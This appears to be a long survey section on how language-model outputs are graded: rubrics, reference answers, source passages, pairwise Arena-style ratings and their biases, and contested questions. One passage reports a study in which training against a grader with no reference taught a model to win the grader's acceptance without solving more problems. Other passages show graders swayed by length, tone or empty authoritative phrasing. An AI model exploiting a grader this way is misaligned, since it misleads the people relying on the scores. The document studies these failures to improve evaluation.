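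A fair test of whether a model's rubrics favor its own answers keeps the answers and the grader fixed and changes only who writes the rubric. Suppose model A's answers score 70% with rubrics written by people and 80% with rubrics written by A, while answers from other model families go from 64% to 66%. A's rubrics raise A's score by 10 points and the others' by 2, so they favor A by 8 points. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compares a rubric from a different model with a second rubric from the same model. This control is useful because a model's rubrics vary each time it writes one.

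*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader and varied which model wrote the rubrics. The task was to predict which of two images people would prefer. The grader matched human choices 79.2% of the time with its own rubrics, 78.3% with GPT-5's and 77.5% with those of a much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Without a rubric, its accuracy was 75.9%. The gaps between writers are small. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it can't show whether a rubric raises the scores of its writer's own answers.

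Two more papers provide evidence that models and experts write different rubrics. In *GenRubric* (2026), rankings from rubrics written by two general-purpose models correlated at only about 0.25 to 0.31 with expert rubrics' rankings of the same answers. *RubricBench* (2026) gave the lowest necessity rating to 17.9% of model-written criteria and 10.1% of human-written ones.

Methods for improving model-written rubrics can add their own bias. Tkachenko and colleagues choose rubrics that score a stronger model's answers above a weaker model's, and delete criteria that clearly favor the weaker model. If the stronger model has a flaw that the weaker one lacks, this procedure could delete the criterion that penalizes that flaw. The example answers should therefore come from several model families.

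Having people write the criteria doesn't stop a grading model from favoring its own answers. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues compared individual graders with a panel of five models. After adjusting for each grader's general leniency, they found that GPT-5 overrated its own answers by 4 to 5 points and Gemma 3 4B by almost 11. Negative criteria made this bias worse. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that models preferred their own medical answers about as strongly with a rubric as without one. But Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found that graders with a rubric showed no preference for exam answers from their own model family.

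### Points as value judgments

The points in a rubric reflect someone's view of how much each criterion matters. In the opening example, an answer that meets only the 5-point criterion ties with one that meets only the 3-point and 2-point criteria, but only because of how the points were assigned.

| Points for the three positive criteria | Names a supporting study, nothing else | Explains causation and terms, but names no study |
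|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 5, 3, 1 | 56% | 44% |
| 1, 1, 1 | 33% | 67% |

Giving every criterion equal points can also skew the score. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) notes that several criteria may describe the same property of an answer, which then counts several times. But experts' weights are not always better. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) compared a benchmark's official weights with equal weights in ten settings and found that the official ones lowered accuracy in four and made no difference in two.

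Recomputing every system's score with other reasonable weights shows whether the results depend on the choice of weights, and it requires no new grading. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a set of investment-banking tasks, tried equal weights and several other scales, and tripled the weight of one category of criteria at a time. No model moved more than one place in the ranking. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), other weightings changed the average scores of three systems by less than 1.5 points and left their order unchanged.

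Rankings are probably this stable because a change in weights that helps a system on one question often hurts it on another. Close comparisons are less stable. *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well models redraw scientific figures, tried twelve sets of weights. Cutting the points for editability from 25 to 15 out of 100 changed one model's result from no detectable benefit to a statistically significant benefit.

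Evaluators should publish the verdict on each criterion along with the total, so that readers who value different things can apply their own weights.

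## What a grading model needs to be shown

Along with the question and the answer being graded, an evaluator can include three things in a grading model's prompt: a rubric, a reference answer, and the source material the system was supposed to use.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that was asked the average cost of a second-floor addition to a house. The system found three passages but replied that they didn't contain enough information to tell. Given only this reply, a grading model found no error in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage gave a price range per square foot.

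### Grading from the answer alone

Grading models tend to give high ratings when they have no reference answer. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes 12 models that rated single answers to 5,000 prompts. The ratings clustered near the top of the scale and changed when the same model rated the same answer again.

In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found in three languages that LLM graders gave wrong answers too much credit when they had no reference answer. Adding one reversed up to 85% of the right-or-wrong verdicts in some settings. Where people had also marked the answers, the changes generally brought the graders' verdicts closer to theirs.

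*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) helps explain this generosity. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark, MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, and experts marked the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then graded the same answers. The experts had marked the graders' own answers too, so the researchers could separate the questions each grader got right from those it got wrong. The table shows how much three of the graders agreed with the experts beyond what would be expected by chance.

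| Grader | Its own answer was | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, the graders agreed with the experts mainly on questions the graders could answer themselves. On the other questions, their agreement was barely better than chance, and using their own answers as references helped little or not at all. Giving them an expert's answer fixed most of the problem, and the small Qwen model with an expert's answer agreed with the experts more than GPT-4o did without one. Checked reference answers are therefore more important when questions are chosen with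 failure filters, because these filters select the questions that the filtering models grade worst without a reference.

Newer models still need a reference answer on hard questions. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as what the median result was for a group of devices. A program computed the correct answers from 45,441 experimental records. Claude Opus 5.5 graded 4,530 replies from six systems. Its agreement with the computed truth was 0.982 when it saw the correct answer and 0.557 when it saw only the question and the reply.

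Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, did little better than chance when grading without the correct answers. Both gave the top rank to the system that answered from memory, which was the worst of the six and right only 4.2% of the time.

### Training against a grader with no reference

Generous grading does more harm when developers train a system to score well with the grader. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, showed this with a small Qwen3 model and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model wrote several answers to each problem and marked them itself without seeing the correct answer. Training then pushed it toward the kind of answer it had accepted. The share of answers it marked correct rose from 0.72 to 0.94, but its true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first.

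If $a$ is the system's accuracy, $t$ is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and $f$ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

$$\text{pass rate} = a\,t + (1-a)\,f$$

In one run, $t$ stayed at about 0.96 while $f$ rose from 0.65 to 0.91. With $a$ at 0.2, this raises the pass rate from 0.71 to 0.92 although the model solves no more problems. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the correct ones, the grader's pass rate did not inflate. The gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed $1-a$, so inflation can be largest on hard questions.

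Using more graders didn't stop them from accepting wrong answers. After training, graders from three model families all accepted the same wrong answer in 65% of cases, averaged over three runs. Making the grader write its own answer before comparing it with the system's worked better. The grader then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when Zhou only told it to recalculate. This worked because the grader could solve 93% of the problems. On programming tasks, the method made the smallest grader less accurate, because most of that grader's own solutions were wrong. The method also requires a final answer that a program can match, and Zhou leaves open-ended answers to future work.

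### Separating the official answer from the criteria

A grader that has a rubric may still need a reference answer. Lin tested this with 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national examinations, covering eight subjects from civics to physics. A strong model first extracted each question's official answer and marking criteria, where the examiners had published them.

GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each wrote three sets of answers, one at each of three levels of reasoning effort. Lin added an empty answer sheet and one containing the official answers. The same six model configurations then graded all eight sheets three times, producing 3,456 verdicts. The empty sheet always scored zero, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks.

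When graders had the full rubric, stronger and more expensive models gave almost the same marks as cheaper ones. The choice of grader explained 0.2% of the variation in scores, while the answer being graded explained 95.6%. More reasoning effort in answering raised Luna's marks by up to 14.3 percentage points, but more reasoning effort in grading changed the marks a grader gave by at most 0.6 points.

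Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions and had the six configurations grade the same answers again. Reliability, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between graders, was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer. Without either, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4 percentage points.

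Without the official answer, graders still separated strong answers from weak ones on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could work out themselves. But on questions they could check only against the official answer, the spread of scores shrank to about a third. This matches Krumdick and colleagues' finding that graders need a reference most when they can't answer the question themselves.

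Lin's study has a small sample and only one regrading per condition. Only five of the 12 questions clearly separated the six writers' answers, so the evidence that criteria are unnecessary comes mostly from those five. Three of the 12 were essays with no official answer, and the graders gave the six writers nearly equal marks on them under every condition. Lin can't tell whether the essays were equally good or the graders couldn't detect the differences.

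No human marked the answers either, so the study shows that the graders were consistent but not that they were right. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric for summaries made grading models agree more with one another but no more with human experts. In one case from *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models gave a Thai bar-exam answer 5.5, 5.5 and 6 points, while three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8.

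Criteria can also matter more than they did in Lin's test. *RAVEL* (2026) found that a rubric helped a grader, though less than a reference did. On the task of writing a complete text, the grader preferred the same piece as people did 92% of the time with both, 72% with only the reference and 56% with only the rubric.

### Giving the grader the sources

A grader can often use source documents to check claims in a long reply that a reference answer doesn't cover. Kumar and colleagues tested three models on 1,100 claims that people had labeled as supported or unsupported by a document. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a grader catches and the share of supported claims it accepts, so 0.5 is chance. The models scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The cheapest model with the document did much better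 than the most expensive one without it, which cost 10 to 17 times as much.

Passages given to a grading model have to contain the evidence needed to check the answer. When Han and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 up to eight retrieved passages instead of the correct answer, its agreement with the truth rose only from 0.557 to 0.576. A few passages can't confirm a median calculated from hundreds of papers. Claude still reported an overall accuracy of 20.8%, close to the true 20.4%, because it rejected a third of the correct answers but accepted 9% of the wrong ones, and these errors nearly canceled out.

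The right passages can be short. In another test, Kumar and colleagues kept only the three source sentences closest to each claim, or 11% of the text. The grader caught 98% as many errors as it did with the full source, though false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. Numbering the sentences of the full source and requiring a citation for every complaint reduced false alarms to 2.88. An irrelevant source can produce more false alarms than no source. The grader raised 20.9 per error-free answer when given the source for another question, compared with 12.4 when given none.

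### When a reference undoes the benefit of the sources

It seems natural to give the grader both the sources and a reference answer. Kumar and colleagues tried this in two tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader. The first used 310 machine-written news summaries in which people had marked the incorrect sentences, and the reference was a person's summary of the same article. The second used factual questions with one correct answer, which served as the reference, and a supporting text served as the source. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that were wrong.

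| Shown to the grader | News summaries: precision | News summaries: balanced accuracy | Single-answer questions: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference or source | 0.544 | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference | 0.535 | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source | 0.739 | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Reference and source | 0.579 | 0.618 | 0.903 |

On the news summaries, showing the grader the article raised precision by 0.195, but adding the reference summary removed 82% of that gain (0.160). The grader flagged 31% of the correct sentences when it had only the article and 70% when it had both. Good summaries of the same article can include different facts, so if a system mentions a true detail that the reference omits, the grader may treat it as unsupported even though the article confirms it.

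Kumar and colleagues suspect that the grader relied on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching an article, but did not test this. The result held in two repeat runs, though with only one grader and one set of summaries.

The reference helped the grader on the single-answer questions. Part of the gain is almost automatic, because a correct reply repeats the reference. But the grader also caught more wrong answers with the reference (88%) than with the source (85%).

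### References that are wrong, incomplete or surprising

Even on single-answer questions, a reference helps only if the grader follows it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked 13 models to grade against the replacements. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at grading against the given reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Half of the answers matched the replacement, so a grader that rejected everything would have scored 50%. The main error was rejecting answers that matched the replacement.

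The cause seems to be a conflict between the replacement answer and what the grader learned in training. When the replacement was the grader's own wrong answer to the question, the drop nearly disappeared. More detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step prompts did not solve the problem, but some newer models did much better. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Qwen3 30B fell to 49.3% without its reasoning mode and to 85.2% with it.

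These replacements were random answers, and some were absurd. With plausible wrong answers, GPT-4o still scored 77.1%. The same problem could arise without any swapping, for example if a record or an office has changed hands since the grader was trained and the reference gives the new holder.

Grading models are sometimes right to reject a reference. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 MT-Bench reference answers they checked, all written by GPT-4, had a wrong result or faulty reasoning. They also edited expert references to make them wrong. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five graders' average agreement with experts was 0.46 with no reference, 0.21 with a wrong one and 0.69 with an expert's. Agreement was 0.61 when the references were GPT-4o answers that people had verified, so checking a model's answer can replace much of the work of writing a reference.

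An incomplete reference causes a milder version of the same error. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a grader given the official legal answers wrongly rejected 10.8% of replies and wrongly accepted 0.9%. Many of the rejected replies may have been consistent with the official answer but less specific.

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, propose a way to use an incomplete list of answers to factual questions:

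1. A model searches Wikipedia using only the question and writes a short note on the evidence. The system's reply can't influence the search.
2. If the reply matches a listed answer, it gets full marks, unless it also contains a serious error.
3. If it doesn't match, the grader checks it against the note.
4. If the note doesn't settle the matter, the grader uses its own knowledge and gives partial credit.

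The researchers found 26 correct answers that the benchmark had labeled wrong. Graders that saw only the reference lists gave these answers an average score of about 0.3, while graders that saw retrieved facts gave them average scores between 0.65 and 0.78. On new answers, the full method had an average error of 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best of eight other graders. It rejected far fewer correct answers than the other graders based on language models, but accepted wrong answers more often than the strictest of them.

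### One acceptable answer or many

Lin found that a grader could grade with little more than the official answer, while Kumar and colleagues found that a reference summary made grading worse. The difference between the tasks helps explain these results. An exam answer that contradicts the official one is usually wrong, but a news summary that differs from the reference may be just as good. Before using a reference, evaluators should ask whether an excellent answer could differ from it in substance. If so, the grader shouldn't count every difference as a mistake.

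*LegalScope* (2026) fits this explanation. Automatic scores correlated with lawyers' scores at 0.910 on public exam answers but only 0.312 on arguments about real cases, where good answers can vary more. The 0.312 comes from only ten prompts, and the two tasks differ in other ways too.

The result in *RAVEL* is harder to explain, because a reference helped its grader judge open-ended writing. This may be because the grader was comparing the overall quality of two texts, and a good example can show the expected standard even if it can't show whether a particular sentence is true. The reference could still bias the grader toward writing that resembles it, so evaluators should test graders on good answers that take a different approach.

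The table lists recommendations based on this evidence. The one on writing quality is the most tentative because none of these studies compared labeling a reference as an example with presenting it as the correct answer.

| What is being graded | What to show the grader | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| A question with one correct answer | A checked reference answer | Accept equivalent wording and reasonable rounding |
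| A question with several correct answers, all known | The full list, with credit for any match | Check that the list really is complete |
| A question with several correct answers, some unknown | The known answers, then evidence found from the question alone | Don't reject a reply just because it isn't on the list |
| A calculation over many documents | The result, computed in advance | A few retrieved passages are not enough |
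| Claims in a summary or report | The relevant source passages | Leave out any sample summary or report |
| Coverage in an open-ended answer | A rubric or a list of key points that allows different approaches | Check factual accuracy separately |
| The quality of a piece of writing | A rubric and perhaps several examples, labeled as examples | Compare the scores with people's judgments |
| A fact that has changed recently | A dated reference answer and a grader that reasons before deciding | Test whether the grader accepts replies that match the reference |
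| A question with no reference or sources | The question and the reply, after the grader has written its own answer | Use this only if the grader can solve such questions and the answers are easy to match; otherwise, use human experts |

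## Grading by comparing two answers

When there is no reference answer, an evaluator can show a person or a grading model two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and combine many of these judgments into a ranking.

### Turning verdicts into ratings

Simple win rates can mislead because some systems face stronger opponents than others. Most rankings therefore use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each system a strength, $\beta$, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

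$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B)}}$$

A program finds the strengths that best fit all the verdicts, usually counting a tie as half a win for each side. Many rankings then convert the strengths to the scale of Elo ratings, which come from chess:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

With a 100-point lead, A wins about 64% of comparisons. A 10-point lead means 51%, and a 400-point lead means 91%.

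Suppose system X wins 60% of its comparisons against opponents rated 900, and system Y wins 45% against opponents rated 1,100. The formula rates X at about 970 and Y at about 1,065, so Y ranks higher despite winning less often.

The model also assumes that a single scale can predict the result for every pair. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. Real verdicts sometimes form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Jahan and colleagues tested three grading models on long answers and found such circles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

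### What comparison gains and loses

Comparing two answers requires no reference answer, and it can reveal differences that don't show up when each answer is rated separately. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, models rated each answer in a pair separately on a five-point scale. Llama 3 70B gave both answers the same rating about 42% of the time, and InternLM2.5 20B did so 69% of the time.

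The ratings are only relative, so if every system improved equally, no rating would change. Adding 100 points to every rating also changes no prediction, so the scale needs a fixed point. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a public ranking based on users' votes, sets Llama 4 Maverick's rating at 1,000.

A wrong answer can also win if the other answer is wrong too. If one answer says ice floats because it traps air, and the other says it floats because cold things are lighter, the better-written one will probably win. Showdown lets voters choose "both good" or "both bad", but its ranking counts either vote as a tie.

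### What people prefer

Jahan and colleagues built LFQA-HP-1M, a dataset of 1.3 million comparisons between long answers to about 300,000 questions. Most of the questions come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where nobody compared the answers directly, so the dataset records a later reply as preferred if it has a higher score than an earlier one. This is an imperfect measure of quality because forum votes can also reward jokes or familiar names.

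The researchers used automatic tools to score nine properties of the answers in 5,074 pairs, then fitted a formula that predicts which answer people preferred. Coherence had the largest weight (0.59), followed by completeness (0.41). In the formula, each extra point of coherence on a five-point scale multiplies an answer's odds of being preferred by about 1.8. Factuality had a weight of only 0.05.

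This doesn't show that readers are indifferent to accuracy. The two answers may often be equally accurate, the automatic check may miss errors, and readers may not notice a false claim. The formula also predicted only 68% of preferences, compared with 69% for GPT-4o and 50% for guessing.

Surge AI reviewed 500 votes from Arena, the best-known public ranking, and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge sells human evaluation, so it has a commercial interest in the question. In one of its examples, the winning reply made up a quote from Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*.

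Length has a larger measured effect. In Showdown, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Voters also favored richer formatting and slower replies. Scale AI suspects that people take a delay as a sign of careful thought. These are correlations, so long or slow answers may win partly because they are better.

### What sways grading models

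Newer models are much less sensitive to the order of the answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the answers in 439 pairs, counted the verdicts that changed, and subtracted the changes that occur when a model sees the same prompt twice. The net change was 37 and 21 verdicts per 100 for the two older OpenAI models, and at most six per 100 for the five models from 2026.

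Other tests found larger effects in some recent models. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) used LLMBar, a set of pairs designed to fool graders, and found that swapping the order changed 14.7% of verdicts from MiniMax-M2.7 and 32% from the small Qwen3-1.7B. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models, showing each pair in both orders so that an unbiased model would choose the first position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of half, but Qwen 3 8B was off by 19 points. Qwen 3 8B also gave highly consistent verdicts when it saw the same prompt again, so repeating a prompt doesn't expose this bias.

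The evidence on how answer length affects verdicts is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between answer length and verdicts in any of their 21 models. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five 2026 models marked down a better answer after it was padded. *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 evaluation of bias mitigation strategies, found that Gemini and Llama models favored longer answers, Claude slightly favored shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral.

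The kind of extra text helps explain these differences. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with equal content. The model marked down obvious filler, but it always preferred answers with added clauses that sounded authoritative and contained no information, and answers with formatting such as headings and bold text.

Emotional tone still affects new grading models. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text and cost about one thirty-seventh as much as a 2026 language model. When they rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Ordinary grading models were about as sensitive to tone. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, which could explain part of the drop.

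The effect of fake citations is harder to interpret. Adding one to the better answer cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 66% to 41%, while adding one to the worse answer raised it to 81%. The models tended to reject answers with invented sources, which might be good judgment.

### Who asks and who votes on Arena

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Anyone can type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote. The ratings therefore show what Arena's visitors like on the questions they choose to ask. By 2024, Arena had more than 1.5 million votes, 19% of them on coding, according to *Chatbot Arena* by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues.

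A change to the product can change the mix of questions, and therefore the ranking, even if no model changes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in May 2026 the company began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. These chats contain longer and harder prompts and more coding.

Voters may also differ from the people an evaluator cares about. Showdown limits voting to verified users, of whom 89% have a college degree and half are under about 31. A ranking based on their votes may not predict what a hospital's patients would prefer.

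### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million Arena comparisons involving 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in Arena, and they disclosed this. They mainly objected that Arena let companies test many unnamed versions of a model and publish only the best one's score. They found 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4.

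Choosing the highest of several noisy scores produces a score that is too high on average, even if every version is identical. For a model that wins about half its comparisons, the standard error of its rating after $n$ votes is roughly

$$\frac{400}{\ln 10} \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. The table shows how far, on average, the highest-rated of several identical copies would exceed its true rating if their errors were independent.

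| Copies tested | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

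The researchers also simulated private testing, and their paper gives two estimates of the gain, about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and noted that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped.

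The table supports LMArena's claim about the size of the gain from luck alone. Larger gains require versions that differ, and LMArena argues that the purpose of a benchmark is to help companies find their best model. That is reasonable if the chosen version is also better elsewhere. But the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in April 2025 was customized for human preference, and Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made this clearer. Even a gain of 10 to 20 points can change ranks when models are close, and companies that test only one version don't get that gain.

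#### Unequal sampling

Arena also showed some companies' models far more often than others'. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest share for a model from Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. More votes make a rating more precise but don't raise it if the Bradley-Terry model is correct. But if preferences are circular, so that voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, how often each pair of models is compared can change the ranking.

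Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, all three get the same rating. If almost nobody compares A with C, the rating model puts A about 141 points ahead of C, even though C usually beats A.

Frequent sampling also gives companies more examples of what users ask. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-Hard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that this test uses only 500 prompts and a language model as the judge, so the result may not apply to human votes.

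LMArena denied favoring large companies. It said that any developer could test versions privately, under a policy public since March 2024, and that it showed the best models more often to improve the user experience. It also disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models' share, saying the share was 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about categories, since Singh and colleagues gave separate figures for fully open-source models (8.9%) and models with downloadable weights (29.7%), which add up to 38.6%.

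#### What Arena has changed

In July 2025, Arena began giving less weight to frequently sampled comparisons, which reduces the effect of unequal sampling but widens the confidence intervals. In September 2025, it began removing votes from people with unusual voting patterns and marking a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough people had voted after its release. Arena has since published its ranking code and a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models had almost disappeared from comparisons, while Arena officially listed only 47 as retired.

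Fresh votes reduce the advantage from private testing, but they don't remove it immediately if the old votes still count. If the best of 27 identical copies is rated 22 points too high after 1,000 votes, another 2,000 votes would reduce the error to about 7 points.

Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies can still test several versions privately, with no fixed limit on the number. Arena shares the results and conversation data with the company. Singh and colleagues had recommended setting a public limit, such as three versions at a time, and permanently publishing every score.

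### Remedies and their limits

#### Swapping the order

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask a grading model twice, once with the answers in each order, and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of grading calls and doesn't correct biases toward length or tone. With human voters, an evaluator can randomize the order of the answers.

Swapping the order of the answers can also lower accuracy. In the 2026 evaluation of mitigation strategies, it reduced accuracy on LLMBar by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points for three models. This may be because conflicting verdicts become ties, and a tie is wrong when one answer is clearly better. With typed decision models, Lukassen and colleagues averaged the probabilities from both orders, which changed accuracy by −0.2 to +3.8 points.

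Asking the same model to vote several times with the two answers in the same order helps little, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that taking the majority of five votes raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on LLMBar only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

#### Adjusting for length

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add the difference in length to the Bradley-Terry formula:

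$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma z)}}, \qquad z = \frac{L_A-L_B}{L_A+L_B}$$

Here $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the lengths of the answers, and $\gamma$ measures how much voters favor length. Dividing by the total length makes a 20-token difference matter more between short answers. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens, $z$ is 0.33, while for answers of 520 and 500 it is 0.02. The full method also adjusts for headings, bold text and lists, but length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose in Arena's ranking and GPT-4o-mini fell below most leading models.

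In Showdown, adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. But if a model's longer answers are better because they explain more, the adjustment removes some of the credit for those better answers, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Arena stopped using the adjustment by default for its search ranking in August 2025 because style had different effects there.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues show that it can be impossible to separate an answer's quality from a grader's bonus for elaboration using comparisons alone. Suppose a grader compares a fixed set of answers, some of which contain elaboration. An elaborated answer with a true quality of 5 and a one-point bonus gets the same verdicts as one with a quality of 6 and no bonus. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not help distinguish these cases.

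Arena's formula avoids this problem because each model writes many answers of different lengths. It still relies on the assumption that a model's longer answers aren't better for other reasons.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues propose two solutions. An evaluator can write the same content in a plain and an elaborated version, so that any difference in the verdicts comes from style. Alternatively, the evaluator can have experts judge at least ten of the answers and use the adjustment only if it brings the ranking closer to theirs. In tests where the quality of the answers was known, the adjustment raised the share of the five best answers that five inexpensive grading models found by 20 to 32 percentage points. It didn't help the strongest models, which had little bias to correct.

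#### Allowing ties

Allowing ties keeps graders from inventing a preference between equal answers. But a tie between two excellent answers has the same effect on the ratings as a tie between two useless ones. Evaluators should therefore record "both good" and "both bad" separately and report how often each system's answers fall into each group. They should also check a sample of the winning answers for factual errors, because a high rating doesn't show how many of those answers were wrong.

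## Grading answers to contested questions

People and grading models comparing two answers to a contested question may pick the one they agree with. Contested questions include whether voting should be compulsory, whether a machine could be conscious, and whether AI will halve the number of lawyers by 2050. Nobody can check the conclusions today, so evaluators need another basis for grading. They can grade the arguments, test whether a system's answers are consistent with one another, measure how far its probabilities are from an expert's, or check whether it covers the main positions fairly.

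### Separating error from values and thin evidence

Experts disagree for different reasons, which call for different treatment.

| Reason | Example: should voting be compulsory? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Error | One expert misreads a table of turnout figures | Mark the mistake as wrong |
| Values | One cares more about participation, the other about personal freedom | Accept both answers if the reasoning is sound |
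| Thin evidence | Nobody knows whether reluctant voters would become better informed | Accept a range of answers and give credit for stating the uncertainty |

To find out why experts disagree about an answer, an evaluator can have them judge it separately, exchange reasons and judge it again. If they agree once someone points out an overlooked fact, the disagreement came from an error. If they don't, the evaluator can ask them to assume the same facts, for example that compulsory voting raises turnout by ten points and leaves voters no better informed. Experts who still disagree probably have different values. If they now agree, thin evidence probably caused the disagreement.

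*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes DTBench, a benchmark that separates questions in a similar way. It covers decision theory, the study of rational choice, and has 407 questions with correct answers and 130 about a model's attitudes, such as what to do in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box that contains a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Philosophers disagree about whether to take both boxes, but it is usually clear what a particular theory recommends. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, leaves the attitude questions out of its DTBench scores because they have no objectively correct answers.

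### Grading the arguments

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on moral reasoning in language models and found that all but one tested the models' verdicts. About 75% compared the verdicts with a reference, such as a crowd's or an expert's judgment. Only 15% assessed whether a verdict was reasonable.

Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people can disagree about many moral questions, so there is often no single correct verdict. They recommend grading the quality of the reasoning, its consistency, and whether the verdict falls within the range that reasonable people could accept. They also want tests to include the irrelevant details found in real situations, because in nearly all the papers, someone had already picked out the morally important facts for the model.

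One proposal is to grade answers to contested questions on their reasoning rather than their conclusions. Evaluators still can't ignore conclusions altogether, because some are indefensible however well a system argues for them. The proposal also helps only if experts agree more about the quality of an argument than about its conclusion.

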